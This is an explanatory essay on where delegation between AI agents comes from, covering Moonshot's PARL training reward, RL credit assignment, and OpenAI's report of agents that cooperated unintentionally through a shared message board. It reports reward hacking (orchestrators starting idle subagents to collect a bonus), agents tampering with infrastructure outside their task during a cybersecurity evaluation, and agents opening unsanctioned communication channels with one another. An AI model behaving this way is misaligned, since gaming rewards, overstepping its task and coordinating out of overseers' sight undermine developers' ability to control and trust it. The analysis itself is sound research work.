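# Is delegation between AI agents trained, reinforced by accident, or emergent?

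## What does it mean to say that delegation was trained, reinforced or emerged?

Delegation between AI agents happens when one language model, working on a task over many steps, hands part of the task to another and uses what comes back. Companies sell products that do this, and some train their models for it. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described agents that began cooperating during training and internal testing, although it had meant them to work alone. They found each other through a shared message board, passed on discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the start of this to "generalization from multi-agent training". The company had taught its models to cooperate on some tasks, through a tool built for that purpose, and it believes the habit then appeared on other tasks where the tool was switched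 off. If so, the behaviour was trained in the sense that training caused it, but not in the sense that anyone intended to teach it for those tasks.

### Agents, harnesses and rewards

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) described agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent is a language model that calls tools such as a web search, reads the results and decides what to do next. A user might ask an agent which of sixty companies changed their chief executive in the past year. The agent could look up the companies in turn, or it could split the list into three lots of twenty and start another agent for each. The agent that divides the job is the orchestrator, and the three it starts are subagents. Each subagent gets a written brief and works in its own context window, the text a model can take in at once, so it normally doesn't see the other subagents'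 searches. It returns a short list of names, and the orchestrator merges the three lists into an answer.

The Research feature that Anthropic built for its Claude models works much like this. Anthropic gave the example of a request for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent failed to find the answer with slow, sequential searches, while an orchestrator with subagents succeeded.

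None of this can happen unless the software around the model allows it. That software, together with its standing instructions, is the harness: it builds the text the model reads, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. Anyone who tests an agent is testing harness and model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of the field, puts the same idea as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation runs:

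π(a | o) = LLM(a | harness(o)), with a ∈ A(harness)

Here o is whatever the agent observes and a is its next action. The left side is the agent's behaviour, meaning how likely it is to take each action. The right side shows that the model receives only the prompt that the harness makes from the observation, and can choose only from the set of actions A that the harness offers. If "start a subagent" is missing from that set, the agent has no official way to delegate, whatever its training. Zhang concludes that the same model trained through a different harness is, for practical purposes, a different agent.

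Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning (RL) to improve the agent at such questions. The agent attempts many questions many times. Each complete attempt, from the question through any subagents' searches to the final answer, is a rollout. A grader scores the rollout, and the score is the reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In this example, it might be the share of the sixty companies that the answer gets right. An agent that worked alone and an agent that used three subagents receive the same reward for the same list. But RL makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in high-scoring rollouts, including steps that the grader didn't score, so if splitting the list tends to give more complete answers, splitting will become more common.

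### Communication, collaboration and delegation

Discussions of AI agents often conflate communication, collaboration and delegation. Communication requires only that one agent read text another produced. Agents collaborate when they adjust their actions toward a shared result. Delegation is narrower, because one agent must give another a piece of work and use what the other returns.

Agents can communicate without intending to, as when one writes itself a reminder in a shared folder and another later finds it. OpenAI thinks some of its agents' contacts began this way. Agents can also collaborate without delegating. Two agents that fix different bugs in one program, and check a shared list to avoid duplicating work, are collaborating although neither has given the other a task. Delegation, in turn, can involve very little collaboration. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (2026), a practitioner's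 guide, describes four designs. In the simplest, the orchestrator needs only one tool and calls a subagent exactly as it would call a file reader. It sends a task, receives one reply and cannot follow up. In the most elaborate, the members of a team message one another directly, and the orchestrator sees only what they report to it. This design requires tools to start agents, wait for them, list them, stop them and send messages in every direction.

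An agent can also start a subagent without delegating anything to it. The grading rules in *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, include starting subagents but never giving them a clear task as a common failure.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* for a thicker definition, in which delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a task, and so makes someone accountable for the outcome. That seems right for deciding how agents ought to pass work to each other. The thin definition is easier to use for finding out where a behaviour comes from, because it is easier to tell from a log that one agent sent a task and used the result than to tell who was responsible. The paper also distinguishes delegation down a hierarchy, from orchestrator to subagent, from delegation among peers. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), coding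 products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor give delegation tools only to the main agent, and each subagent works in isolation. This is hierarchical delegation, whereas the agents on OpenAI's message board were peers. Training in one kind might carry over to the other, but that would need evidence.

Even hierarchical delegation involves several separate skills. Zhang lists five decisions that an orchestrator makes: when to start a subagent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. Zhang found no explicit RL method for training the decision to stop in a hand-picked pool of 84 publications and other sources, complete to May 2026. So a model that was "trained to delegate" may have been trained to start subagents but not to decide when enough of them have reported.

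### Four possible origins

A developer, a user or an outside researcher who sees an agent delegate can suspect any of four causes, and each predicts something different.

| Origin | What happened | What one should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The harness or the prompt tells the model to delegate | Delegation vanishes when someone removes the instruction |
| Deliberate training | Developers chose examples, tools or rewards in order to produce delegation | Delegation appears where the training tool is present |
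| Incidental reinforcement | Delegation occurred in rollouts that scored well, so RL strengthened it although nobody aimed at it | Delegation grows over an RL run |
| Generalisation | The model picked up the habit from human text or from other training | Delegation is present before the RL run, or appears in settings where nobody trained it |

The predictions are less clear-cut in practice. The easiest test is to remove an instruction, and product engineers run a rough version of it whenever they rewrite a prompt. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started fifty subagents for a simple query, so the engineers added rules to the prompts: one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. An agent that then keeps to those numbers is following instructions. The earlier behavior is harder to classify, because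 presumably nobody had asked for fifty subagents. If an experimenter removes both the instruction about subagents and the tool for starting them, delegation will stop, but the experimenter won't learn what the model would have chosen with the tool still available. If delegation stops when only the instruction is removed, the instruction triggered it, but the model may still have learned the skill in training.

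If delegation was deliberately trained, the main question is how narrowly the models learned it. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that it trains its frontier models to communicate when they have a specific collaboration tool, which lets them start a small number of subagents and share out tasks. If the models had learned to communicate only when they had the tool, agents without it would always have worked alone, but in rare cases during training they worked together.

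An increase in delegation over an RL run is weaker evidence of incidental reinforcement than it looks, because rewarding delegation directly would also produce an increase. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the grader scored. Rollouts also tend to get longer during some training runs, and longer rollouts leave more room to delegate, so the number of delegations per rollout can rise even if the model is no more likely to delegate at each step.

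Testing for generalisation requires knowing the model's starting rate, which is how often it showed the behaviour before RL began. For example, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 maths questions and found that it already produced a fair amount of self-reflection, stopping to re-examine its own work. Many researchers had credited RL with teaching this behaviour to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

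The most careful tracing of this sort is *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which follows the word "wait" through 120 versions of openly available models. Reasoning models write "wait" before reconsidering a step. The paper counts it per thousand tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), so that longer attempts don't inflate the count. In 18 runs, developers had applied RL directly to a base model that lacked the word. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed close to absent in 17 of the runs. After developers fine-tuned models on written-out reasoning, 13 of 14 began using the word. In OLMo-3, whose makers released every stage of its training, the rate was 0.04 per thousand tokens after the first stage and 4.03 after the second, when reasoning of that kind entered the training data. RL later raised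 it from about 5 to nearly 13.

In OLMo-3, the word "wait" came from training data, and reinforcement then made it more frequent. Reinforcement does not always have this effect. A different RL recipe run from the same base left the word's frequency roughly unchanged, and the researchers' own recipe removed it from a model they had fine-tuned to use it. In the one exception among the 18 runs, the base model had written "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and after RL the model wrote it 0.29 times per thousand. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was already latent in that base. A word that is absent is hard to distinguish from one that is too rare to notice, and RL can make a rare word more common.

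Using a word takes a model almost no compute and no tool, so the findings don't transfer directly to delegation. The method does, and so does the lesson that several origins can combine to produce a behaviour. In OpenAI's account of its own agents, deliberate training with the collaboration tool came first, the habit generalised to tasks without the tool, and RL then reinforced it. The agents also needed a place where one could find another's notes, which is a feature of the setting rather than the model. For each of these factors, it is more useful to ask whether the behaviour would have appeared without it than whether it was the real cause.

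### Two senses of "emergent"

People who call a behaviour emergent may mean that nobody designed it. Anthropic used the word this way when it wrote that multi-agent systems have "emergent behaviors, which arise without specific programming", and gave the example that a small change to the lead agent can unpredictably change what the subagents do. People may also make the stronger claim that nothing selected for the behaviour, so no reward, intended or otherwise, made it more likely.

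A behaviour can be emergent in the first sense and still be a product of reward. In *Logic-RL* (2025), a model trained with RL began to revisit its earlier steps and try alternative strategies. The paper describes these behaviours as emerging because they were "not explicitly planted into training corpus", but they emerged in a process that rewarded some attempts over others. They appeared within ten training steps, and the words that mark them became steadily more frequent, with no sudden jump. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) describes such selection directly, reporting that RL "selectively amplifies empirically useful behaviors" and suppresses others.

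Researchers disagree about whether RL can create a behaviour or only make an existing one more frequent. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) sums up the debate by saying that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when given enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already reach. If delegation works the same way, "it emerged during RL" will usually mean that it became common enough for someone to notice.

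OpenAI's technical report calls the message board "emergent" and also says that training reinforced the agents' use of improvised channels. These statements are compatible because the first is about what the developers intended and the second is about what training reinforced. A company can truthfully deny having aimed at a behaviour that its own reward produced. The developers' plans and task designs can settle whether they intended the behaviour. Settling whether training reinforced it requires training records that show whether rollouts in which agents collaborated scored better than those in which they did not.

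### Products, training runs and internal tests

Most people encounter delegation in finished products, but the best-documented case of unplanned collaboration involved OpenAI agents running mainly on a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents' contacts began during training runs in May 2026 and resumed in July, when OpenAI was evaluating the model's cybersecurity skills.

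These conditions differ in ways that matter for working out where delegation came from. In a product, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed while the user works, and the company has chosen the harness and its instructions with users in mind. In a training run, the weights change in response to reward, and the harness can vary from task to task. OpenAI turns on multi-agent features for some of its training tasks and intends to keep agents apart in most of them. In an internal evaluation, the weights are usually fixed again, but the company may remove safeguards and detailed instructions to see the most the model can do.

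A test that OpenAI built after the incident shows how much the stripping matters. It measures how often a model tampers with infrastructure outside its task during the same cybersecurity evaluation. In preliminary experiments, the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could reduce the rate to less than one per cent of what it was under the lighter prompts that the company uses for research models. Delegation might respond quite differently from tampering, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a paying customer would see the July behaviour.

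The two kinds of case also leave different evidence. Anyone can vary a product's prompt and watch how it delegates, but outsiders usually can't see how it was trained. Zhang therefore treats product documentation as evidence of how companies deploy agents, not how they train them. In May 2026 the survey found only one company, Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, that had publicly described using RL to train an orchestrator. The public material on Codex and Claude Code didn't establish whether their developers had done the same. OpenAI's August report later provided some of this information for its own models. In a training run, the developer can count a behaviour at every stage and compare it with the rewards, but outsiders depend on what the developer publishes, unless it releases the intermediate versions, as the makers of OLMo-3 did.

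## Do developers deliberately train models to delegate?

At least two companies deliberately train models to delegate. Moonshot AI has published the reward it used to teach one of its Kimi models to start and direct subagents. OpenAI has confirmed in a few sentences, without giving a formula, that it trains its frontier models to delegate. Moonshot's account is more useful because its engineers also describe how such training can fail, with the model settling into working alone even though it has the tools to start subagents.

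Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 early in 2026 with a mode called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator delegates tasks to subagents. Moonshot trained the orchestrator to do this with a method it named parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the orchestrator has two tools for delegating, in addition to the usual search, browsing and code tools. One creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt that sets out its role, and the other sends a task to an existing subagent. The subagent works through the task with its own tools and returns a single message.

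### Only the orchestrator learns

PARL trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from earlier in its training. Moonshot first used small models as subagents, for efficiency, and later switched to larger ones.

The Kimi team froze the subagents mainly because the score for a final answer reveals little about how well each agent did. Suppose an orchestrator splits the list of sixty companies among three subagents, and two search perfectly while the third misses half its names. The answer would get a low score, and if RL updated all four agents on that score, it would make the two good searches less likely along with the bad one. If the answer came out right despite one subagent's mistake, RL would reinforce the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The team also wanted to avoid unstable training, presumably because an orchestrator can't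 easily learn what its subagents are good at while they keep changing.

When the subagents are frozen, their replies reach the orchestrator as outside information, much like search results. RL adjusts how the orchestrator divides the work, writes the briefs and uses the replies. Some noise remains, because a good brief can still lead to a poor search. The paper *E³-Orch* (August 2026) also trains only the orchestrator and treats the workers as part of its environment.

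PARL trains a model to hand out work, but the agents that receive the work don't learn from the exchange. PARL therefore can't explain how a model would learn to accept work from another agent or bargain with an equal.

### Having the tool is not enough

The reward for each rollout has three parts:

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

Here x is the task and y is the solution. The last term, r_perf, scores the quality of the solution. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and r_finish rewards it according to how many of the assigned subtasks the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two bonuses count.

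Moonshot added r_parallel to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step after another. The technical report describes this as a local optimum, meaning a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best available. The report doesn't explain how a model gets stuck there, but a model that already searches competently will probably do worse when it first tries to delegate, because its briefs are vague and its subagents repeat each other's work. RL would then make delegation rarer, and the model would never get the practice it needs to make delegation worthwhile. Moonshot's RL algorithm compares the reward of each attempt with the average over several attempts at the same task, so if none of those attempts uses a subagent, the comparison provides no information about whether subagents help.

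In its launch post on the Kimi site, Moonshot calls serial collapse a common failure and notes that it occurs even though the orchestrator can run agents in parallel. That counts against the idea that a capable model will delegate simply because it has subagents available. In Moonshot's experience, a model with a subagent tool may need a further incentive before it uses the tool regularly enough to learn from it.

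It is unclear how strong the push has to be. Moonshot doesn't report how often its orchestrators collapsed, and neither its description of the method nor its swarm results include a run without the bonus. It also doesn't report how often K2.5 delegated before RL. Moonshot had already fine-tuned the model on example responses, and its description of that stage mentions precise tool-calling but not delegation. The evidence for serial collapse is therefore the account of engineers who ran into a problem and built a remedy. I doubt they invented the problem, but a published comparison would be much better evidence, and other groups' experiments with outcome reward alone are a more direct test.

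A later help page, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, defines serial collapse differently, as the orchestrator handing the whole job to one subagent. That would still be delegation, though it would serve no purpose. The technical report's definition, in which the orchestrator starts no subagents, fits the reward better, because a bonus for starting subagents is an obvious way to correct that problem.

### Subagents started for the bonus

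If a developer rewards a model for starting subagents, the model can earn that reward by starting subagents it doesn't need. The Kimi team calls this spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend. To prevent it, the team also rewards the model for finished subtasks.

A hypothetical example shows how the terms interact. Suppose that early in training, an orchestrator scores 0.6 on average when it answers alone and 0.5 when it delegates, because it is still bad at delegating. Each bonus adds 0.2. By the end of training, practice has raised the score for real delegation to 0.75, and the bonuses are gone.

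| Strategy | Answer, early | Bonus for starting subagents | Bonus for finished subtasks | Total, early | Total, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Start idle subagents and work alone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Delegate real subtasks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

With no bonuses, working alone earns the most reward early in training, and the model collapses into serial work. With only the bonus for starting subagents, starting idle ones earns 0.8 and real delegation earns 0.7, so RL would favour idle subagents. Real delegation earns the most early on only when there is also a bonus for finished subtasks, r_finish. Even then, an orchestrator could hand out trivial subtasks that any subagent would finish, and r_finish alone wouldn't prevent this.

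Moonshot addresses this by gradually lowering λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, which is known as annealing. The launch post describes the effect as a shift from encouraging parallel work to rewarding success at the task. In the example, idle subagents lose their advantage once the bonuses are gone, while real delegation still scores higher because its answers have improved. If practice had raised delegation's score only to 0.55, the model would have drifted back towards working alone.

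The delegation that remains at the end of training may be useful, but some of it could be left over from the period when delegation earned a bonus. RL puts little pressure on a model to drop a habit that neither helps nor hurts its score.

The training curves don't show whether the bonus or better answers sustained the rise in parallelism. Accuracy and the degree of parallelism both increased during training, and the team designed the bonus to produce the early increase in parallelism. If parallelism kept rising after the bonus had shrunk to almost nothing, better answers were probably sustaining it. But the team's description of the reward gives neither the weights nor the schedule for reducing them, so readers can't tell where on the curve the bonus stopped mattering.

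### A step budget that favours teams

Moonshot also changed how it counts the cost of an attempt. An ordinary count adds up every step by every agent. Moonshot counts critical steps, which follow the slowest branch at each stage:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾ ), for t = 1, …, T

An attempt has T stages. In stage t, the orchestrator takes S_main steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents. Subagent i takes S_sub,i steps, and only the largest S_sub,i in the group counts toward the sum.

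Suppose each of the sixty companies takes one search. An agent working alone needs 60 critical steps. An orchestrator that uses one step to start three subagents, each with twenty companies, needs only 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps, although the agents take 61 steps in total. If it divides the list badly and gives one subagent forty companies, it needs 41 critical steps. If it starts six subagents with ten companies each, it needs 11, and adding a seventh to recheck five of the companies doesn't change that number.

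So the measure rewards an even split, and a useless subagent doesn't change the orchestrator's score as long as it finishes before the slowest one. The reward in *E³-Orch* combines task performance with the completeness of the plan, meaning whether the plan is well formed and executable, and subtracts a penalty for the resources used to carry it out. A useless subagent therefore lowers the reward. *E³-Orch* also branches its rollouts at the orchestrator's decisions, so that training can compare several ways of dividing the work from the same starting point.

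Moonshot limits the number of critical steps in each attempt during training. If the limit in the example were 30, an agent working alone would run out of steps halfway down the list, while three subagents would finish with nine to spare. According to the launch post, the purpose is to "force parallel strategies to emerge" by making sequential work impractical. These strategies are emergent in the sense that nobody at Moonshot specified them, but training did select for them.

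The training tasks also encouraged delegation. Moonshot wrote synthetic prompts that require either a wide search across many independent sources or a deep search that follows several lines of reasoning and combines them at the end. It also wrote prompts for analyzing long documents and for downloading large numbers of files. A single agent working sequentially would struggle to finish these tasks within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel, but the Kimi team explains that the mix of tasks is designed to give parallel work a natural advantage.

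By the end of training, annealing had removed the reward for starting subagents, but the tasks and step limit that Moonshot had chosen to make delegation succeed were still in place. Someone who saw only the final reward could therefore mistake the delegation for incidental. To tell deliberate training from incidental reinforcement, one has to know why the developer chose the tasks and limits as well as what the grader scored.

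### What the swarm gained

The technical report compares K2.5 working alone with K2.5 in swarm mode on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web. WideSearch tasks require long lists of items, and answers lose points for both missing and wrong items. Moonshot built the third set itself, with tasks such as reading more than a hundred documents or writing over 100,000 words.

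| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 Agent Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's in-house tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp could come from memory. In the run where the single agent scored 60.6, a task counted as failed if the agent's context window overflowed. When Moonshot let the agent discard its history each time it passed a limit and carry on, its score rose to 74.9, only 3.5 points behind the swarm. The swarm's orchestrator fills its window slowly because the subagents send back only short results, and the Kimi team itself describes the swarm as a form of context management. The in-house result also deserves less weight, because Moonshot designed those tasks to reward splitting the work.

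The speed results are clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a score of 30 per cent about three times as fast as the single agent, and a score of 70 per cent about 4.5 times as fast. The single agent took roughly four times as long to reach the higher score as the lower one. The launch post gives the same range, 3 to 4.5 times, as a reduction in critical steps. Neither running time nor critical steps measures total computation, and a swarm can finish sooner while using far more of it.

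The table compares the finished model with and without the swarm. It shows that delegation helps, which gives developers a reason to train for it and might lead RL to reinforce it. Measuring how much of the delegation PARL produced would require testing a version of K2.5 from before PARL with the same tools.

K2.5's instructions also encourage delegation. The swarm's system prompt tells it to work with the highest efficiency and lists the subagent tools, without ordering it to use them. But the description of the tool for assigning tasks advises launching several agents at once "whenever possible". In the report's showcase example, a user asks for a web page based on 32 recordings of a video game, and K2.5 starts 32 subagents, one for each recording. Its reasoning cites a rule in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, that large videos should go to subagents in parallel. Later in the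 same job, K2.5 starts nine more subagents to cut short clips, without mentioning the file. One run can evidently include both delegation that follows instructions and delegation that the model chose, or at least didn't trace to a rule.

### Later Kimi models

Moonshot advertised a swarm of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls for Kimi K2.5, and the K2.6 announcement from Kimi lists higher limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. The training method seems to have stayed much the same, since the K2.6 help page describes the same frozen subagents and the same three reward components.

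Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, another page about K2.6, makes a bolder claim, that the swarm has a boss, employees and a division of labour all designed by the AI and not by humans. This is fair as a description of a single job. Nobody at Moonshot decides in advance how many subagents a question needs or what each should do, and K2.5's orchestrator already created its specialists during the task. But people at Moonshot decided that there should be an orchestrator, gave it tools for creating subagents, rewarded it for using them and set limits that an agent working alone would exceed. That training made the model more likely to start a team, which it then designs itself.

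Moonshot's public pages on the swarm in Kimi K3, released in July 2026, give less detail about training. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page that offers users a "K3 Swarm" model, still credits PARL. It repeats the 3 to 4.5 range for saved critical steps that Moonshot had published for K2.5, so the figure is probably not a new measurement. The launch post (Kimi, 2026) mentions an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events with more than twenty subagents running at once, but doesn't explain how K3 learned to use them, and leaves further details of training to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Neither the launch post nor the help page shows whether Moonshot changed the reward for K3.

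In the K3 launch post, Moonshot warns of "excessive proactiveness". It says that because it trained K3 with particular emphasis on long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. It recommends setting explicit limits in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md. The warning doesn't mention subagents, so it isn't evidence that K3 delegates unasked. But Moonshot is acknowledging that training for one kind of task can change a model's behaviour on others, which would also happen if the effects of training with a delegation tool generalised.

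### OpenAI's collaboration tool

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained its models with the collaboration tool when it explained why its agents had been talking to one another. According to the technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the purpose was to work faster and distribute work across agents. The model decides whether to launch subagents, and the agents can then exchange information through the tool. OpenAI's model uses only a few subagents, while Moonshot's orchestrator can start a hundred or more.

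This is deliberate training. OpenAI is the only source for the claim and doesn't report how often its models delegate when they have the tool. But it is describing its own training and had no obvious reason to make this part up.

The passage leaves out most of the details that Moonshot published. It doesn't explain whether OpenAI rewarded the model for starting subagents or only for its results. The closest it comes is a remark that, in training with the tool, collaborating with other agents "is beneficial", which would be true whether collaboration led to better answers or OpenAI rewarded it directly. The difference matters for how a habit might spread, because a model rewarded for every contact with another agent could learn to seek contact for its own sake. A model rewarded only for results would have more reason to learn when contact helps.

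The passage also doesn't make clear which agents learn. In Moonshot's PARL, the subagents are frozen and each sends back one message. OpenAI describes agents that exchange information "with each other", which suggests that messages go both ways. If OpenAI updates the agents at both ends, its models would practice answering requests as well as making them. That would be closer to what agents need on a message board, where no one is in charge and a request goes unanswered unless another agent takes it up. PARL offers much less of this practice. The existence of OpenAI's training doesn't establish that it led to the message board.

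### What other developers have published

Zhang's survey is the broadest check on the rest of the industry, and it found such a disclosure only from Moonshot. Its sources were hand-picked and stopped in May 2026, so it could have missed a disclosure by Google, xAI or another maker of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), either because the source wasn't included or because the disclosure came later. The survey is good evidence that such disclosures were rare, but it can't establish that any particular company had made none.

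The survey did not establish whether Anthropic deliberately trains its models to delegate. The prompts in Anthropic's research system set limits on subagents, but this doesn't settle the question, because the limits could be restraining a habit learned in training or could equally be correcting a model that was guessing because it had no training in delegation.

A company that doesn't say whether it trains models to delegate may have no such training, or may consider its training methods a trade secret, so little can be inferred from its silence. For example, the survey left the question open for Codex, and three months later OpenAI confirmed the training in a report on an incident.

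## How can reinforcement learning strengthen a behaviour nobody designed?

Moonshot gave its orchestrator extra reward for starting subagents. Reinforcement learning can also make delegation more common without that bonus, if attempts that include delegation tend to score above average. Whether and how fast this happens depends on how often the model delegates at the start of training and on which agent receives the reward when one helps another.

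### From a score to a stronger habit

Most RL for language models uses some form of policy gradient. The policy is the model's rule for choosing its next step: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. After each attempt, the training software compares the reward with a baseline, roughly the score one would expect on that task. If the attempt beats the baseline, the software changes the weights so that every step in it becomes slightly more likely in the same circumstances. If the attempt falls short, every step becomes slightly less likely. In symbols, one update is

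θ ← θ + h · A · Σₜ ∇θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ), with A = R − b

Here θ is the model's weights and h is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. R is the reward, b is the baseline, and their difference A is the advantage. The action at step t is aₜ, and sₜ is everything the agent had read and written up to then. The gradient term gives the direction of the weight change that makes that action more likely. Because the same A multiplies every term in the sum, an action that produced the success and an action that merely came before it are reinforced equally.

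Developers have to get the baseline from somewhere. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the advantage for answers that score 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

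Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the question about the sixty companies and gets three right. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77. If one of the correct attempts used subagents, the step that started them gets the same +1.29 as every other step in that attempt. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

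The credit assignment problem also arises within one agent's attempt, where a single score has to cover a long chain of decisions. Even so, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls an outcome reward spread over the whole attempt "the workhorse". *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) calls it positive-credit contamination when miscalculations and irrelevant detours gain credit because the attempt recovers from them. The researchers built an artificial task in which they knew the best action at every step. A model that received credit step by step learned better in every setting than one that received a single shared score, and the gap widened when attempts were longer, good actions rarer or groups smaller. Conversely, *R³L* (2026) points out that a mistake at the last step counts against all the sound reasoning before it.

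Many of these errors roughly cancel out over thousands of attempts, because a useless step turns up in failed attempts about as often as in successful ones. A behaviour grows steadily if it raises the average score. It can also grow because it is linked to another behaviour that does. For example, an update that favours careful planning may also lead the model to use more subagents if the same weights drive both.

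### Why the starting rate matters so much

A simple calculation illustrates how reinforcement depends on what the model already does, though it does not represent any laboratory's training run.

Suppose a model has only one choice to make. It delegates with probability p and otherwise works alone. Working alone succeeds with probability V, and delegating raises that to V + D. Training adjusts the log-odds of delegating, ln(p/(1−p)), which are 0 at 50 per cent and about −4.6 at 1 per cent. A successful attempt that delegated pushes the log-odds up in proportion to 1−p, and a successful attempt that worked alone pushes them down in proportion to p. On average, one update changes the log-odds by

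h · [p(1−p)(V + D) − (1−p)p · V] = h · p(1−p) · D

V cancels, leaving the benefit D multiplied by p(1−p). This factor is largest when the model does both things often enough for training to compare them. When p is 50 per cent the factor is 0.25, and when p is 1 per cent it is about 0.01, so the same benefit moves the log-odds roughly 25 times as fast at 50 per cent. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would rescale D but leave p(1−p) unchanged.

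If one treats the updates as a continuous process, the number needed to go from a starting rate p₀ to 50 per cent is

T = (2L + e^L − e^−L) / (hD), where L = ln((1−p₀)/p₀)

With h = 1 and D = 0.2, meaning that delegation adds twenty percentage points to the chance of success, the formula gives these values:

| Starting rate | Updates until the model delegates half the time |
|---|---|
| 30% | 18 |
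| 10% | 66 |
| 1% | 541 |
| 0.1% | 5,064 |
| 0 | never |

When a behaviour starts out rare, the number of updates it needs to reach 50 per cent of attempts is roughly inversely proportional to its starting rate. A model that starts by delegating in 1 per cent of attempts takes 475 updates to reach 10 per cent, 66 more to reach 50 per cent, and another 66 to reach 90 per cent. A developer who checked the attempts occasionally would see almost no delegation for most of the run and then a great deal of it, even though the same update rule applied throughout.

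The probability of delegation is rarely exactly zero, because a language model gives some small probability to almost any text. But training samples a limited number of attempts. If a model starts out delegating in 1 per cent of attempts, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain any delegation, compared with 57 per cent at a starting rate of 10 per cent. A behaviour can easily be so rare that the training run ends before it occurs in a successful attempt.

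The calculation also leaves out competition from other good strategies. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, one of which starts with a probability of 94 per cent. When the best action started at 5 per cent and a worse alternative at 1 per cent, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When those two starting probabilities were swapped, the best action at first became rarer, because training favoured the more common alternative, and the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from that alternative. For an agent, the alternative might be a tidier way of working alone. D can also change during training. If it is negative early on, the same formula makes delegation die out, which would produce the serial collapse that Moonshot described.

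The starting point also matters in GRPO, which has a more exact theory. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the trained model's chance of solving a question follows a recursion that includes the reference model's chance of solving it. This recursion can have more than one fixed point.

Generalisation and reinforcement are therefore complementary explanations. A habit picked up from human text, or from training with a collaboration tool, sets the rate at which a model first delegates, and reinforcement then increases that rate. In the example, 300 updates would take a model from 10 per cent to well past half, but a model that began at 1 per cent would still delegate only rarely at the end. A model that began at 10 per cent but received no reward for the results of delegating would stay at 10 per cent.

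### Experiments that change the starting rate

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* tested this idea on reasoning habits by training two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models began with similarly low scores and went through identical RL, with 250 steps and four attempts per puzzle. Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30. Before RL, Qwen checked its intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches far more often than Llama.

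The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed Llama's behaviours directly. They fine-tuned it on worked puzzles, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed the missing behaviours, and the same RL then brought it to Qwen's level. Llama did not improve when the fine-tuning examples contained empty reasoning or placeholder text of matching length, so longer answers alone can't explain the gain. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones, provided they displayed the behaviours. The researchers also gave Llama further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that often displayed these behaviours, and it again caught up with Qwen. An equal amount of text that rarely displayed them gave limited improvement.

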